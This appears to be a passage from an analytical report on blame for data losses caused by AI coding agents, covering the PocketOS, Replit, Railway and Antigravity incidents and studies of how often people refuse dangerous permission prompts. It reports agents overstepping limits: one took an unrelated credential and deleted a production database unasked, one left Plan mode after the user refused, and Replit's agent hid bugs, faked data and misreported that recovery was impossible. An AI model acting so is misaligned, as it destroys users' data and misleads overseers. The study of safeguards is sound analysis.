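On 20 February Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was partly about which Amazon business the event belonged to.

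Amazon traced the December outage to a misconfigured role, the set of permissions that determines which AWS resources a person or program may change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the use of an AI tool a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

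This defence is mainly about access rights, which, unlike prompts, determine whether AWS carries out a command it receives. If the engineer's role had not allowed the deletion, AWS would have blocked it even with every prompt switched off. Because the role did allow it, a prompt may have been the last check, and Amazon did not say in its statement whether one appeared.

Kiro's later documentation doesn't settle that question. According to the *Autopilot* page, which Amazon updated in August 2026, the agent by default runs commands without asking for approval at each step. According to another page, Kiro asks before running any command, though users can choose to trust similar commands in future. Both could be true if the default mode skips the prompt only for commands the user already trusts. The software may also have changed since December 2025.

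Amazon's defence also doesn't involve the deliberate choice that the argument about prompts relies on. A person who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has decided to do without the checks, but an engineer whose permissions were "broader than expected" may not have known how much the role allowed. In a large company, an administrator may have set up the role and someone else run the agent, so "user error" could mean either person's mistake. Amazon's staff were also under some pressure to use the tool. Engadget reports that management wanted 80% of them to use it every week and closely tracked adoption.

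The comparison with manual work correctly shows that the outage could have happened without AI, since the same role would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand. But it doesn't show that an engineer fixing a minor bug would have been as likely to tear down a live service. In the Hacker News thread about the Mac, one person made a similar comparison, pointing out that humans also delete databases by accident. Another replied that an agent works much faster and can make several such mistakes at once.

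The cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn (2026) argued in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon usually owns up to its outages and disputes the coverage only when someone mentions AI. In his view, the company was laying off staff, pressing the rest to use AI tools and then blaming them for poor supervision. This may explain why Amazon responded so forcefully, but it doesn't refute the claim about the role.

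Amazon's response to the December outage is better evidence that the fault was shared. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. If a second engineer's approval was a reasonable safeguard afterwards, Amazon was partly responsible for not requiring it before.

Amazon came close to saying so in March 2026, when it disputed another Financial Times report, about outages on its shopping site. It said only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, but conceded that its own systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. According to Quinn, the engineer in that case had followed wrong advice from an AI tool that had read outdated internal documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that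 the reference was gone before staff met to discuss them.

Amazon also tells Kiro's customers in its *Security considerations*, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." It warns that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and that the risk is much higher with `/tools trust-all`, the command that turns off the prompts. It tells users to back up their data first, give the agent minimal permissions and never use the command in production.

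### Experts who want the switch

Some programmers defend permission-bypass mode because they depend on it. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) told Claude Code enthusiasts that the mode made the program feel like a completely different product. In one case, the agent spent 40 minutes getting a new AI model to run on unfamiliar hardware while Willison had breakfast. The audience cheered when told to always use the mode, but not when told a moment later never to use it. Willison worried most that an attacker could plant instructions in text the agent reads, and ended the talk by recommending the mode inside a sandbox.

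In *Claude Code is my computer*, the developer steipete described using the flag on an everyday Mac for two months, which saved about an hour a day and caused no damage. The developer acknowledged that Anthropic intended the flag for containers and that a bad instruction could in theory destroy the system, and so kept hourly backups and a full copy of the disk. Steipete recommended the same approach only to people with solid backups who were "comfortable with calculated risks".

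Zechner (2025) took the idea furthest in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. Zechner's agent, pi, has no permission prompts and "assumes you know what you're doing". Zechner calls the safeguards in other agents mostly "security theater", because an agent that can write and run code can get around them. Zechner argues that everyone turns the prompts off anyway to get work done, and that anyone uneasy can run pi in a container or choose another tool.

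Zechner's argument is mostly about preventing an agent from leaking private data, where an attacker may be looking for a way past every check. But when a model writes `rm -rf ~/` by mistake, nobody is trying to get past the checks, so a fairly crude one might catch the command.

In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher worries more about engineers who keep permission prompts on than about those who turn them off. Claude asks to write a script, then to run it, then to fix a bug and run it again. After a series of harmless requests, the engineer approves the next one without really reading it. Fisher would instead control what the agent can reach, as companies do with employees. Nobody approves each script an employee writes, but the company's systems check whether that employee may read or change a given file. On this view, the mistake is leaving powerful credentials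 where the agent can use them.

Fisher's solution suits databases and online services, which can check credentials. It takes more work on a personal computer, where the agent normally has all the user's privileges. The equivalent there is a container or a separate user account.

Some Antigravity users strongly wanted to get rid of the approval prompts. In the forum thread *Auto execution set to “always proceed” does not behave as expected*, a user complained of still having to manually accept most terminal commands. The user understood the risks and Google's caution, but wanted Google to rename the option or add a truly unrestricted one. Others reported the same problem, and one participant published a patch that made the setting work.

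In the Hacker News thread, one programmer called AI tools "unusable" with the prompts on, because approving every action meant an interruption every 3 to 15 seconds. Another approved every command and still found the agent much faster than working by hand.

These are good reasons for vendors to keep the switch. They also strengthen the case against a user who understood the risk and insisted on taking it. Even RedIron78, after losing files, hoped for a solution that would not reduce "the autonomy we currently enjoy". But the argument is much weaker against someone like Tassos, the photographer who lost his D: drive. He was not a developer and may not have known what an unrestricted shell command could do. People who want an agent to work without interruption may still accept a single prompt before it erases a whole drive.

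### Whether accepting the risk means accepting the blame

The user who lost the C: drive replied to critics that permission to delete a few temporary folders did not include permission to erase the computer. Turning off the prompts lets the agent choose how to do a task without asking for approval at each step, but it doesn't expand the task. The comparison with an intern also supports this, since someone who lends an intern a laptop to tidy one folder may have been careless but has not agreed to lose everything else on it.

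Defenders can accept all of this because they need only claim that the user accepted a risk. One Hacker News commenter argued that every programmer has run a careless delete command because it usually saves time, and that with agents too "the benefits are worth the risk". On this view, a user who benefits from the time an agent saves must also bear the loss when it fails.

How far that answer applies depends on the risk the user expected. Before anything went wrong, steipete wrote that the whole system might be lost, and prepared for that. Someone who expected the agent, at worst, to break the project it was working on had accepted a much smaller risk.

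A second objection is that turning off the prompts was at most one cause of the loss. Suppose the user would have seen and refused the command if a prompt had appeared. The files would then have survived if the user had left the prompts on, but also if the model hadn't issued the faulty command. Showing that the user's choice was a cause therefore doesn't show that the user deserves all the blame, or even most of it.

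The defenders' best reply is that the two causes differ in who could have controlled them at the time. Models will sometimes write bad commands, and users know or should know this. Only the user decides which files those commands can reach, and setting up a container or a backup is a small burden compared with the loss. This reply is strongest when the user knew about these precautions and the vendor had no equally easy way to prevent the damage.

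The C: drive user objected that a tool is pointless if the user has to check every line of code it writes. That is a fair answer to critics who expect users to review each command, but a weaker one to Fisher, who would have the user limit the agent's access once and then let it work. It is therefore more defensible to blame the user for running the agent where it could destroy files they needed to keep than for failing to read the commands.

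## The case that the vendor bears much of the blame

A user who runs an agent among irreplaceable files takes a risk, but the vendor helped create it. Most people who blame vendors also assign the user some blame. Tassos, the photographer who lost his D: drive, said both sides were at fault, and so did several programmers after the software company PocketOS lost its database in April 2026.

They blame the vendor on four grounds: its model chose the wrong command, it built the setting that let the command run unseen, it could have stopped a command that was obviously catastrophic, and it promoted unattended work as a reason to use the product. Vendors can answer all four, though some of the answers are much better than others.

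### The wrong command, the switch and the missing block

A person who asks an agent to clear a cache has asked for something safe. If the agent turns that request into a harmful command, the mistake arose inside the product. Vendors reply that language models are known to make such mistakes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, Abdelwahab remarked that a "next word predictor machine" will do what such machines do.

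In a Hacker News discussion of the PocketOS loss, one commenter took this further, arguing that a model can in principle produce any sequence of words, so any failure that engineering doesn't prevent will happen eventually. Another objected that by the same logic we should expect ceilings to collapse because their molecules move at random, and that what matters is how likely the failure is.

Both points count against vendors at least as much as against users. Cursor had a reported one million daily users (Fortune, 2025). A mistake with odds of one in a million per user per day would affect about one Cursor user every day, while any given user could work for decades without seeing it. If likelihood is what matters, only the vendor has the usage data to estimate it.

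The complaint about the switch itself is the weakest of the four, because experienced programmers wanted it and could move to a tool like Zechner's pi if a vendor removed it. Critics have a stronger case when they object to how a vendor labels and explains the switch.

The charge about catastrophic commands is much stronger, at least for commands that would be wrong in almost any project. Nobody who asks for a cache cleanup wants `rmdir /s /q d:\`, and a harness can flag that command without any information about the user's work. Vendors can fairly answer that filters miss unusual commands, but plain commands have emptied people's drives.

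Vendors also learn from other people's accidents in a way that users can't. When Antigravity wiped a second user's drive in July 2026, Google had known about Tassos's case for months, while that user may never have heard of it. A vendor can say that a fix takes time and that such losses are rare, but each similar report makes that excuse weaker.

### How vendors have sold unattended work

Google introduced Antigravity to developers on 20 November 2025 as a platform for agents that "autonomously plan, execute, and verify complex tasks" in the editor, the terminal and the browser (Google, 2025). VentureBeat quoted another launch text in which Google said it hoped to let "anyone with an idea" build it. According to The Register, Google also advertised the product to the hobbyist "vibe-coding in their spare time", which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little or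 no review. Tassos was similar to the customers Google described.

Google named trust as one of Antigravity's four principles, along with autonomy, feedback and self-improvement. VentureBeat's account suggests that this was a claim about how well users can follow the agent, not a promise of safety, though it sounds like one. Google thought that other tools showed users either everything the agent did or almost nothing, and that neither built trust. Antigravity was supposed to give them useful context about the agent's work, but an agent can explain its work clearly and still delete the wrong folder.

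Google's caution took the form of an allowlist and a denylist in the product's settings. Both require the user to know which commands are dangerous, and "anyone with an idea" includes many people who don't.

By its 2026 developer conference, Google was "accelerating the shift from prompts to action", according to its *Building the agentic future* (2026). The line shows that Google was selling agents on what they did rather than what they wrote. It isn't an invitation to turn confirmation off, because "prompts" here means the user's instructions to the model, not the harness's requests for permission.

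Cursor has promoted long runs too. In an interview on the website of its supplier, Anthropic, Cursor's chief executive Michael Truell described "remote coding agents that can run for long periods of time" and return with a video of what they had run and tested. In January 2026 Cursor published the article *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Willison reports that one of its projects was a web browser built by thousands of agents working in parallel.

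These examples are less damaging to Cursor than they look. Truell was talking about giving agents "their own computer", and an agent on a separate machine can't delete the user's photographs. Fortune also reported in December 2025 that Truell had cautioned people about vibe coding. When Cursor released Auto-review, in which a second model decides which actions need approval, it told users in *Auto-review Run Mode* to treat the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It told anyone who wanted strict control to use an allowlist and approve all other calls themselves.

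Anthropic promotes unattended work the most explicitly. In *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website on 7 August 2026, Vorwerck (2026) announced that Claude now worked "9x longer between interruptions" than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m., and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, all 550 employees had Claude Code, whatever their job, and one of its managers said that staff no longer had to "monitor their agents for hours on end".

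In the same article, Vorwerck also warns that skipping permission checks entirely is how "the occasional deleted production resource" gets through. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletions in their settings. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

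Anthropic was advertising auto mode partly as a safer replacement for permission bypass, so the article is poor evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to use bypass mode. It is still good evidence that Anthropic expects people to leave agents running while they sleep, when they can't check anything by hand.

Replit, which sells an AI coding service, made the broadest claim. In late 2025, The Register quoted Replit's promise to make vibe coding "accessible to everyone" and wrote, in the publication's own words, that Replit billed itself as a safe tool. According to Replit's documentation, customers on the Core plan can now restore a production database to any point in the previous seven days. That is more useful than a warning if the customer notices the loss within a week.

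### What advertising can prove

A vendor's marketing shows who it wanted as users and how it expected them to use the product. If a company markets its agent to hobbyists, it can't reasonably argue that only trained programmers should have used it. If it advertises overnight runs, it can't fault a user for not watching every command. A vendor has a stronger argument when it says the user should have prepared the machine before leaving the agent alone, because that is compatible with its advertising.

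The Register reports that Tassos used Antigravity the way Google advertised it, but not that an advertisement led him to select Turbo. He might have chosen it because the prompts annoyed him or because somebody online recommended it.

Anthropic's article appeared in August 2026, so it can't have influenced the people who lost files in 2025. A general slogan about autonomy is also weaker evidence than a specific promise that a product will block a particular kind of damage. The founder of PocketOS accused Cursor of making such a promise.

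### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's top model. He published his account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch between two credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

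To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` instruction. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the live production database.

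The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups on the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also contacted a lawyer, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

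His post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by 30 April, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had recovered the data by then. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Before the recovery, PocketOS had spent a weekend without three months of its records.

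### Whether Crane had turned the prompts off

Nobody has established whether Cursor's auto-run was on. Crane's account doesn't mention the setting. Some readers assumed it was on, and one Hacker News commenter wrote that PocketOS had been running the agent "in YOLO mode". Another quoted a later post in which Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and that he had been in Plan mode, Cursor's propose-only setting. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, a short news summary, also describes him as using only Plan mode and reviewing every line. The blog VibecodedThis noted that PocketOS's confirmation settings had not been made public.

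If Crane was in Plan mode, the agent did something the mode should have prevented. Cursor had been receiving complaints of this kind, although one commenter thought Crane must be lying or exaggerating. In the forum thread *I can't believe this bug is back again*, from April 2026, a user running the same model reported that the agent had asked to leave Plan mode. The harness recorded that the user had rejected the switch, then switched anyway. The user caught it before the agent changed any files. Cursor replied that this was "a class of bug we're already tracking" and that it couldn't say when it would be fixed. A reply in another thread, *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, called that behaviour a known issue. Neither thread is about PocketOS, but together they make Crane's account believable.

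Plan mode still leaves the question about auto-run open, because Cursor controls the two separately. Even if the agent had slipped out of Plan mode, the run mode should have determined whether the `curl` command waited for approval. So either auto-run or an allowlist let the command through, someone approved it, or a fault caused Cursor to skip the check. Approval is the least likely explanation, because Crane described the agent as acting entirely on its own initiative. If Cursor kept records of the session, they might show which of these happened.

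### Four parties to one deletion

Railway's share of the blame is the best documented, because Railway conceded much of it. Customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through Railway's website, but until that week, deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but also acknowledged that the AI had reached an old part of the API that lacked the delay.

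Abdelwahab's defence is that the API worked as designed. It received a valid token and a valid instruction, and carried out the instruction as it would for any automated script. Crane had complained that there was no prompt to type DELETE first. Several programmers found this complaint absurd, since an API is a channel between programs and has no screen to type on. They also expected that an agent trying to delete the volume would have confirmed its own request.

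That is a good answer to Crane's demand for a confirmation step, though he had specified one that an agent couldn't complete by itself. But it doesn't address the missing undo period. A delay allows recovery even when the deletion was confirmed, whether a person, a script or a model made the mistake, and Railway already had one on its website.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned him. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single environment within a single project. PocketOS had a token for the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route through Railway's setup pages produced a token with more access than the job required.

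The narrower token types might not have helped. They limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do, so that a token for managing web addresses could never delete a disk. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf offers permissions that specific. The agent also wrote afterwards that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If they did, as one commenter inferred, even a token restricted to staging might have been able to delete it.

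Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protection it didn't deliver. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". He also quotes the agent's written explanation, in which it listed the rules it had been given and wrote that it had broken all of them.

That explanation is weaker evidence than Crane thought. As Hacker News commenters pointed out, a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer rather than recalling its reasons. The rule it quoted about destructive actions, which Crane believed to be Cursor's, was about git commands, so it didn't clearly cover a web request to a hosting company. The documentation is better evidence, although "can stop" is not a promise to stop everything. Crane's quoting it after the loss also doesn't show that he had read it before, though he did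 later write on Hacker News that PocketOS had "followed all Cursor rules".

Commenters argued over whether he was entitled to believe Cursor. One thought that a customer who pays for guardrails may expect them to exist in code, not just as instructions to the model. Another replied that anyone who understood language models would know that Cursor couldn't control everything they did. A third answered that "at some point you have to trust vendors", and gave the example of Amazon's storage service, whose customers accept its promises about durability without knowing how Amazon keeps them.

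The third commenter has the stronger argument when a vendor makes a specific claim about its own software. Cursor can't control what a model writes, but it does control which commands the harness runs, and it can inspect that code more easily than a customer can. The argument is weaker for a developer as experienced as Crane, who could have tested the guardrail on a disposable volume.

Anthropic supplied the model, and Crane left the question of the company's responsibility for a later article. The model's conduct here was worse than the slips that wiped home folders, where a mistaken `~/` or a lost quotation mark spoiled a command meant to carry out the task. This time the model searched an unrelated file for a credential and used it on a live service nobody had directed it to. A harness can limit the damage from such behaviour, but the tendency comes largely from training, which neither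 Cursor nor Crane controlled.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have answered him in the first days. ABC News had asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either about its part in the loss when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Cursor could truthfully have said that the token and the backups were outside its control, and Anthropic could truthfully have said that it warns customers to limit what an agent can reach. Neither defense would explain why an agent working on a staging task deleted a disk.

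PocketOS also made mistakes, which Crane's post hardly mentions. The company kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. It had no recent copy of its database outside Railway, which warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticised Railway's all-powerful tokens but also asked why PocketOS was storing one in its code. Others were harsher, including one programmer who wrote, "I kept reading and reading to find the part where the author took responsibility." Crane answered on Hacker News that he thought the company had protected all its keys, and that it had trusted the backups of a widely used provider.

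The trade publication Techzine instead blamed the system more than one careless customer, because PocketOS was using standard tools that their makers promote for professional work. That argument is persuasive about the deletion but less so about the backups, since keeping a copy with a second provider was common advice long before coding agents existed.

The model, the harness and the token together explain why the volume was deleted. The missing undo period and the missing outside copy explain why a nine-second mistake took up a weekend and might have wiped out three months of records. Railway and PocketOS bear most of the blame for that damage, and either could have prevented nearly all of it alone. A person who asks only whether Crane had turned off Cursor's prompts will overlook these causes.

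### Losses with no known switch to blame

Vendors are usually defended on the grounds that the user turned off a safeguard, but that isn't established in the Replit case. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's entire production database in July 2025, The Register did not report that the customer had declined or disabled a confirmation prompt. Replit may still have offered one, but without evidence that it did, the customer can't be blamed for turning it off.

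Replit also had fewer others to share the blame with, because it provided both the agent and the database service, while PocketOS got them from two different companies. Replit could therefore have kept its agent away from live data without asking the customer to configure anything. It could still reply that a customer with a valuable database should keep a separate copy, a fair point that people also made about PocketOS.

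The agent's next actions are harder to excuse. According to The Register, it covered up bugs and produced fake data, and Replit's platform told the customer that it couldn't restore the database. The customer tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Another customer might have believed the message and lost the data. Even when users are at fault for the first mistake, it is hard to blame them for false advice about how to repair it.

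A similar incident happened at Railway three months after PocketOS. A customer asked Railway's own agent to set up a new program beside a live application. The agent created a database for the new program but connected the program to the production database instead, which overwrote the customer's data. The customer asked Railway for help in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026).

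Railway's automated support refused, classing the loss as the result of "user-initiated actions", a category that it said "includes actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". It also told denseflux twice to turn on backups, and insisted that the customer's cheap plan included them. When denseflux posted a screenshot showing that it didn't, the bot apologised for the error but still refused.

In April Abdelwahab had written that Railway's philosophy was to make every action reversible, and that its agent held destructive operations for the user to review. Neither protection prevented this customer's loss. The new 48-hour delay on deleting volumes may not have covered overwriting data, and changing a program's settings may not have counted as destructive. A Hacker News commenter had already reported a similar failure in April. When asked to enlarge a database volume, Railway's agent replaced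 it with an empty one and moved it from Europe to the United States.

The bot's phrase is a very weak form of the user-error defence. The customer had started the task, and in that sense initiated everything that followed. But Railway's agent chose the wrong database on Railway's own platform, and the thread doesn't mention any safety setting that the customer had changed. The remaining criticism is that denseflux could have exported a copy by hand before letting an agent work on the application. That would have been wise, but Railway could also have had its agent make a copy first.

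## Whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped the damage

If the user would have approved the destructive command when asked, the files would have been lost even with the prompts on. People who blame the user for turning the prompts off usually assume the user would have refused.

Nobody can rerun a real incident with confirmation prompts turned on, but researchers have measured how often people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic ran by far the largest of these tests.

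### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

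Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

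| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose that 100 users each receive one dangerous command and nothing else protects their files. All 100 lose data with the prompts off, and about 86 still lose data with the prompts on if users refuse at the rate found in the experiment. Turning the prompts off therefore accounts for about 14 of the 100 losses. It accounts for 17 if users refuse at the early-session rate, and only 5 if they refuse at the rate seen after 50 prompts.

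The late rate may be the better guide for someone who turned off the prompts to let an agent work for hours, because they would otherwise have answered dozens. But fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who approved everything without reading would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to introduce the dangerous command.

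Prompts should work better when the damage takes many commands. In one case from Zhong and colleagues' collection, Codex deleted a user's photographs over two days. If a user had a 13.6% chance of refusing each of ten dangerous commands, the chance of refusing at least one would be 77%. That assumes each decision is independent, but someone who doesn't read the first prompt probably won't read the tenth. When a whole drive or home folder disappeared, a single command was often enough to delete it.

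### Whether real users would do better

The most obvious objection is that the testers had nothing to lose. Someone with family photographs on the same disk has a much better reason to read the prompt. But other features of the test should have made refusal more likely. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was supposed to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was.

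The average tester may also be a poor stand-in for the users the user-error defence is about. Many of those users turned the prompts off because they found them annoying. If they had been forced to keep the prompts on, they would probably have paid less attention to them than the average tester did.

Anthropic chose the dangerous commands and published the result to justify a change to its product, and a low score for human reviewers helped its case. But the result is also awkward for Anthropic, because manual approval had been Claude Code's default until that month. Having reported such a low refusal rate, Anthropic can't easily tell a customer that leaving the prompts on would have saved the files.

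In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode had still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on planted instructions, though not of the experiment with testers.

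In a discussion that eicker started on the forum Lemmy, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had surveyed "the dumbest 1100 people". Another said they had never seen anyone review the thirtieth prompt for `grep`, a harmless search command. A third said they approved everything because the money and the responsibility were someone else's.

Two smaller experiments by outside researchers found much higher refusal rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions by an office agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requested actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the agent might build a file from private data and then ask to send it to an approved recipient.

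Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt showed the exact details, and to 33% when it also showed the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth version explained what the action would do given those steps, and volunteers approved 24%. Only 20 people used each version, so the drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance.

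*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who did not work in software. In one group, 34 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day and had to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. One of the seven would have permanently deleted an old work timesheet, and 22 of the 34 participants refused it.

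| Experiment and type of prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt during coding | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences explained | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, plain-language description | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

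These results show that people can refuse harmful requests, even without technical training. But judging requests was the participants' main task, and they saw bad ones often. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how a programmer would encounter a destructive command. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when unsafe requests are rare.

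Careful review also takes time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the one that explained the consequences. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

People who choose to be asked won't necessarily review requests more strictly. In another of Yan's groups, people first set their own rules, and most chose "ask" for deletions. When the assistant then asked to delete the timesheet, 17 of the 29 people who saw the prompt (59%) approved it, compared with 35% in the group that was asked to approve everything. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because people who had banned deletions never saw the prompt.

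Prompts may also help by keeping the user at the keyboard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in. A user who is present to answer prompts might notice that the agent has misunderstood the task and stop it before it writes a destructive command. Anthropic's experiment could not measure this benefit because the dangerous command appeared without any earlier sign of a misunderstanding.

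### What users do with ordinary prompts

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its engineers had earlier reported 93%. Neither figure shows that users approve prompts without reading them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only that command would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic compares individual permission requests with the written plans Claude presents for approval. Users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests, so they clearly don't approve everything they are shown. Approval fatigue could explain the gap, but it would probably exist even if everyone read every prompt. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be the normal way to ask for changes, whereas most single commands are routine steps in work they have already requested.

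Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and only from accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. An AI model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

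Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The comparison leaves out permission-bypass mode, so it doesn't show what happens when a user switches the prompts off. Anthropic would have to grade flagged bypass sessions in the same way to find out. If 7% of those sessions contained serious unrequested harm, prompts would seem to add almost no protection, whereas if 30% did, prompts would seem to prevent most of the harm.

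Even the comparison between manual approval and auto mode is uncertain. People may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems, and this would raise the manual figure. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. But they show that serious harm still happens in sessions with manual approval, either because the user approved the action or because an earlier permission covered it.

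Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were, especially about deletions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything.

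One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the C: drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. This person usually asked why the agent wanted to delete something and, if the reason was good, deleted it by hand. A confirmation prompt could well prevent damage for a user like that.

Wu and colleagues also found signs of inattention. They asked developers about seven kinds of action, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For each kind, including destructive commands, the share was between 21% and 36%. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

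Knowing about accidents didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have led them both to hear of more incidents and to approve more requests. A user's skill or knowledge of the risk is therefore poor evidence that they would have read a particular prompt.

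The surveys and Anthropic's experiment can both be right. People who intend to be careful with deletions must first notice that a command deletes something, and they won't if they have stopped reading the prompts. Many people also overestimate how careful they are.

Users were clicking through prompts without reading them long before coding agents existed. Wang and colleagues compare agents' prompts with browser warnings about insecure connections, where users clicked through more than 90% of the warnings without reading them. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study of Android phones, which found that few users paid attention to the permission screens or understood them. Companies that relied on frequent prompts in 2025 could have known that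 many users would stop reading them.

Hossain and colleagues conclude from a 2013 study of browser warnings that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so this history doesn't mean that all warnings fail. Wang and colleagues still consider human approval indispensable, because a request to an agent is often vague and only the user knows what it means.

### Prompts that hide the danger

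Careful reading helps only if the prompt shows what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt did not show this in 31 of their 290 reports.

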